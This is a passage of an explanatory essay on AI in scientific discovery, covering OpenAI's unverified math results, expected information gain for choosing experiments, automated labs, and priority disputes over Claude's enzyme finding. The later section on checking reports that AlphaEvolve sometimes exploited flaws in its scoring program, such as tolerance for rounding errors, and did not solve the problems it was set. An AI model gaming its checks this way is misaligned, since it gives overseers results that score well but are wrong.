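Results without a Lean proof have been less reliable. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, and it revised 14 more. The share of results with Lean proofs was still about 42 per cent by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain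 errors, possibly serious ones. This is a reasonable expectation for the unchecked results as a group, but it is little help in judging any particular one.

The model's success rate is also uncertain. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. That gives a published success rate of 9 per cent, but OpenAI may have left out solutions it found uninteresting. It released prompts for only ten of the results, and told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, replied that such claims should count as unverified until others can use the model to replicate them.

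If the proofs are correct, they are derived structure that was new to people, like a Go move that professionals had never considered. How the model found them matters for predicting what it can do next, but doesn't affect whether they are valid.

### Choosing what to measure

Where computation can't settle a question, a system has to decide which experiment to run. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much it can be expected to reduce uncertainty. If θ is the unknown fact and Y is the result of experiment e, the expected information gain is

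EIG(e) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | Y)].

This is the current entropy of θ minus the average entropy that will remain after seeing the result. It equals the mutual information between θ and the result, so it is an advance estimate of how much outside information the experiment will supply.

Suppose exactly one of eight catalysts makes a reaction work, and each is equally likely. The entropy is 3 bits. Testing a single catalyst has a one in eight chance of finding the one that works, and otherwise leaves seven candidates, or 2.81 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 2.46 bits, so the expected gain is 0.54 bits. Testing a mixture of four always leaves four candidates, for a gain of 1 bit. If the catalysts don't interfere with one another, three tests that each halve the candidates are enough to find the right one.

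Errors reduce the gain. An equivalent formula is

EIG(e) = H(Y) − E[H(Y | θ)],

where the second term is the part of the result's entropy that is only noise. If the test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the noise takes away 0.47 bits. The mixture then gains 0.53 bits and the single catalyst 0.25.

If testing the mixture costs three times as much as testing one catalyst, the mixture test yields 0.18 bits per unit of cost, compared with 0.25 for a single test, so testing catalysts one at a time becomes better value.

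The calculation covers only the hypotheses on the list. If none of the eight catalysts works, mixed tests will keep failing until one untested catalyst is left, and the system will identify that one as the answer by elimination. The formula does not help detect that the list itself is wrong, so someone has to suspect it.

### Automated laboratories

Robots can run such experiments without a break. In 2020 Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool had a mobile robot mix and test materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, choosing each batch based on earlier results, and found a mixture six times as active as those it started with. People had chosen the ingredients and the range of amounts.

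A more ambitious project, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led to a dispute about what counts as a discovery. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays. In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as novel, in 17 days with little human help. Models trained on published papers generated the first recipes, which produced 35 of the 41. The A-Lab made the other six only after it improved the recipes using results from its failed attempts, so its experiments supplied information that the papers lacked.

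The A-Lab tried 355 recipes, or about 21 a day, while AlphaGo Zero played more than a million games a day. If the lab had recorded only whether each recipe succeeded, the results would have supplied about 340 bits of information in total, given the success rate of 37 per cent. The X-ray measurements supplied more because they also showed which unwanted compounds had formed.

A group of chemists that included Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the measurements and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. The targets came from computer predictions in which each kind of metal atom has its own place in the crystal. In many real crystals, different metals share the same places at random, and chemists already knew these disordered versions of many of the targets. The A-Lab's software often could not distinguish the ordered versions from the disordered ones. The Berkeley team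 replied that a human expert could analyse the X-ray data better, but that the project had shown that a laboratory could plan and carry out syntheses on its own. That defence is fair for the robots, but it doesn't support the claim that the materials were new, which depended on the software that interpreted the results.

Language models have since taken over more of the planning. Gabe Gomes's group at Carnegie Mellon University described a system called Coscientist in December 2023. GPT-4 looked up known reactions and wrote the instructions for a robot to carry them out, while people moved the sample plates between machines. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger project. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions for making a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. People prepared and loaded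 the materials and supervised. The cost of the protein fell from $698 to $422 a gram. The project improved a known process, but nobody could have computed which mixtures would be cheapest.

Claude, Anthropic's model, has also designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign against 15 targets, with minimal human involvement after a detailed first prompt. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, designs worked for 14 of the targets, and the two versions of Claude had hit rates of 26.7 and 22.6 per cent when they worked on all the targets in one session. The usual rate is 10 to 15 per cent. The comparison is rough because hit rates depend heavily on the target. In this campaign they ranged from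 zero to 90 per cent, and researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively.

Better proposals also make each test more informative. A yes-or-no test carries at most 0.54 bits when the chance of success is 12.5 per cent, and at most 0.84 bits when it is 26.7 per cent. The campaign used the laboratory mainly to check finished designs. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two testing companies, says the next phase is a system that designs thousands of molecules, has an automated laboratory test them and learns from the data.

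### Who discovered the enzymes?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a biological discovery that it said Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), compared the discovery to CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

Anthropic's scientists asked for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and supplied five known examples. About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching databases of DNA from oceans, soil and other places. They found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for closer study, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports. One copy found that some of the genes, in viruses that infect bacteria, sat next to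 a row of short repeated sequences. Anthropic named this system ART, and its function is still unknown. Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) carries a New York Times report on the dispute. Mestre first found the enzymes in 2022, and his colleagues called them "jumbotrons". They had not published the work, but they had used Claude to write code and edit text, and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. Mestre fears that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic denies training Claude on any user transcripts, and says that its biologists can't see them and that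 it knows of no earlier publication describing the system.

Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that he and many others in the field already knew of Mestre's enzymes. Mestre's evidence that Claude did not find them independently is the similarity of the two projects. The enzymes are rare, their repeats are hard to tell from random sequence, and Claude reanalysed the same 2022 experiment that his group had used. But anyone looking for unusual reverse transcriptases might notice the same repeats and turn to the same public data, and Mestre accepts that coincidences happen.

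Claude could also have learned the sequences from a patent application rather than from private conversations. In 2023 the company ReNegade Therapeutics filed an application that covered Mestre's enzymes among others. Patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after the first filing, so the sequences may have been public before Claude's latest training, even without a description of the whole system. Anthropic could settle much of the question by publishing the full prompts and logs, and by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre began using Claude.

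Even working fully independently, Claude's agents would have found a pattern that others had overlooked in existing records. People had collected and sequenced the samples, and the DNA databases already contained the repeats. Learning what the enzymes do will require new experiments.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint that month about its solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Infobae reports that two mathematicians who had been working on it accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Scientists increasingly use these models in their unpublished work, so such disputes will be hard to avoid.

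### Filling in the blanks

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in March 2025 that language models don't create new knowledge. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025) summarises his view that they fill gaps between known facts, which he called "manifold filling". He wrote that a real breakthrough requires questioning what one has been taught and asking questions nobody expected, whereas he thought training produces obedient helpers.

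One reader replied that most human inventions also combine existing techniques. The blogger Andy Masley goes further and argues that new knowledge is trivial to produce. He asked Claude how many orders of avocado toast would pay for renovating a railway station in Washington. The answer was roughly half a billion, which probably nobody had known before. But he suspects that the sceptics mean new *concepts*, and there he partly agrees. He finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if its training data contained no hint of them. A commenter on his post points out that people did not invent them from nothing either, since the idea developed in pieces over centuries.

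The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against a simple version of Wolf's claim. If solving a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades is only filling a gap, then so is most of what mathematicians do. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results as counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs, so the results were not mainly lucky finds from searching through cases. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an earlier disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points had already led to further work by others.

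There is less evidence for or against his more demanding point, about asking unexpected questions. Erdős posed the problems in Epoch AI's test, and Anthropic's scientists told Claude what kind of enzyme to look for. But several mathematicians told Scientific American that the model had probably posed some of the questions in OpenAI's release itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. Even if the mathematicians are right, choosing a good question within an established field is different from inventing a concept such as the negative numbers. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text from before a conceptual advance and see whether it could make that advance.

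According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by OpenAI's earlier results but pointed out that mathematics provides right-or-wrong feedback and unlimited practice problems, while cancer research does not. The record so far supports him, since the most impressive results are in mathematics, while the biological ones are either optimisations of known processes or early findings. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the geneticist Aaron Engelhart says the enzyme results are very interesting but don't demonstrate gene editing.

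### Checking, waiting and learning from the results

When AI can generate proposals quickly, checking them becomes a larger share of the work. The 372 results in OpenAI's release took about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time, not counting failures. If an expert needed 20 hours to check each of the 722 manuscripts, which is quick for research mathematics, checking them all would take about eight years of full-time work. Poor writing makes checking slower. Infobae reported that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the texts AI slop, and that another mathematician could not understand the paper on one of his own favourite problems.

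Lean reduces the reading but can add a lot of writing. A prose proof can cite a known theorem in one line, but a Lean proof needs that theorem in its library. OpenAI's earlier proof about distances between points took 18 pages in prose. Epoch AI reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because a deep theorem it relied on also had to be formalised. Less new formalisation is needed as the library grows, and models now do much of it. For the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to find a solution and 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. People still have to check that the formal statement is the right one and decide whether the result matters.

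If the program that scores a search's results has flaws, the search can find wrong answers that score well. When Terence Tao and others applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in 2025, it sometimes exploited flaws such as tolerance for small rounding errors instead of solving the problem. They had to rewrite the scoring program and run the search again.

Physical processes limit how fast experiments can run. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that making and testing a designed protein takes weeks, however quickly a model designs it. A company can build more laboratories, but that won't make cells grow faster or shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

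Sometimes more money can't buy more data. Grosso and colleagues note that gravitational-wave detectors record only tens to hundreds of events a year, and that cosmologists have only one universe to observe. By contrast, the Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million collisions a second, and automatic systems have microseconds to decide which to keep. Later analysis can't recover the discarded collisions, so a better model helps only if it runs early enough to influence what the detector records.

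A model can build on new results only if it has access to them. AlphaProof learns from its own proofs, but FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do not change their language models. AlphaEvolve did speed up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1 per cent. In most systems, a model gets new results only when a developer includes them in the next round of training or when the model looks them up. Epoch AI treats training on published solutions as a threat to its test, because later models may have memorised them, but developers publish solutions so that later models can use them.

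The amounts are tiny compared with ordinary training data. If the manuscripts average 20,000 tokens, all 722 contain about 14 million, or one millionth of Llama 3's training set. For a model to learn much from them, developers would probably have to remove the wrong ones and then rewrite and expand the rest, as they do with other small collections. A record of failed methods is also useful, because it helps later searches avoid repeating them. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model could not solve.
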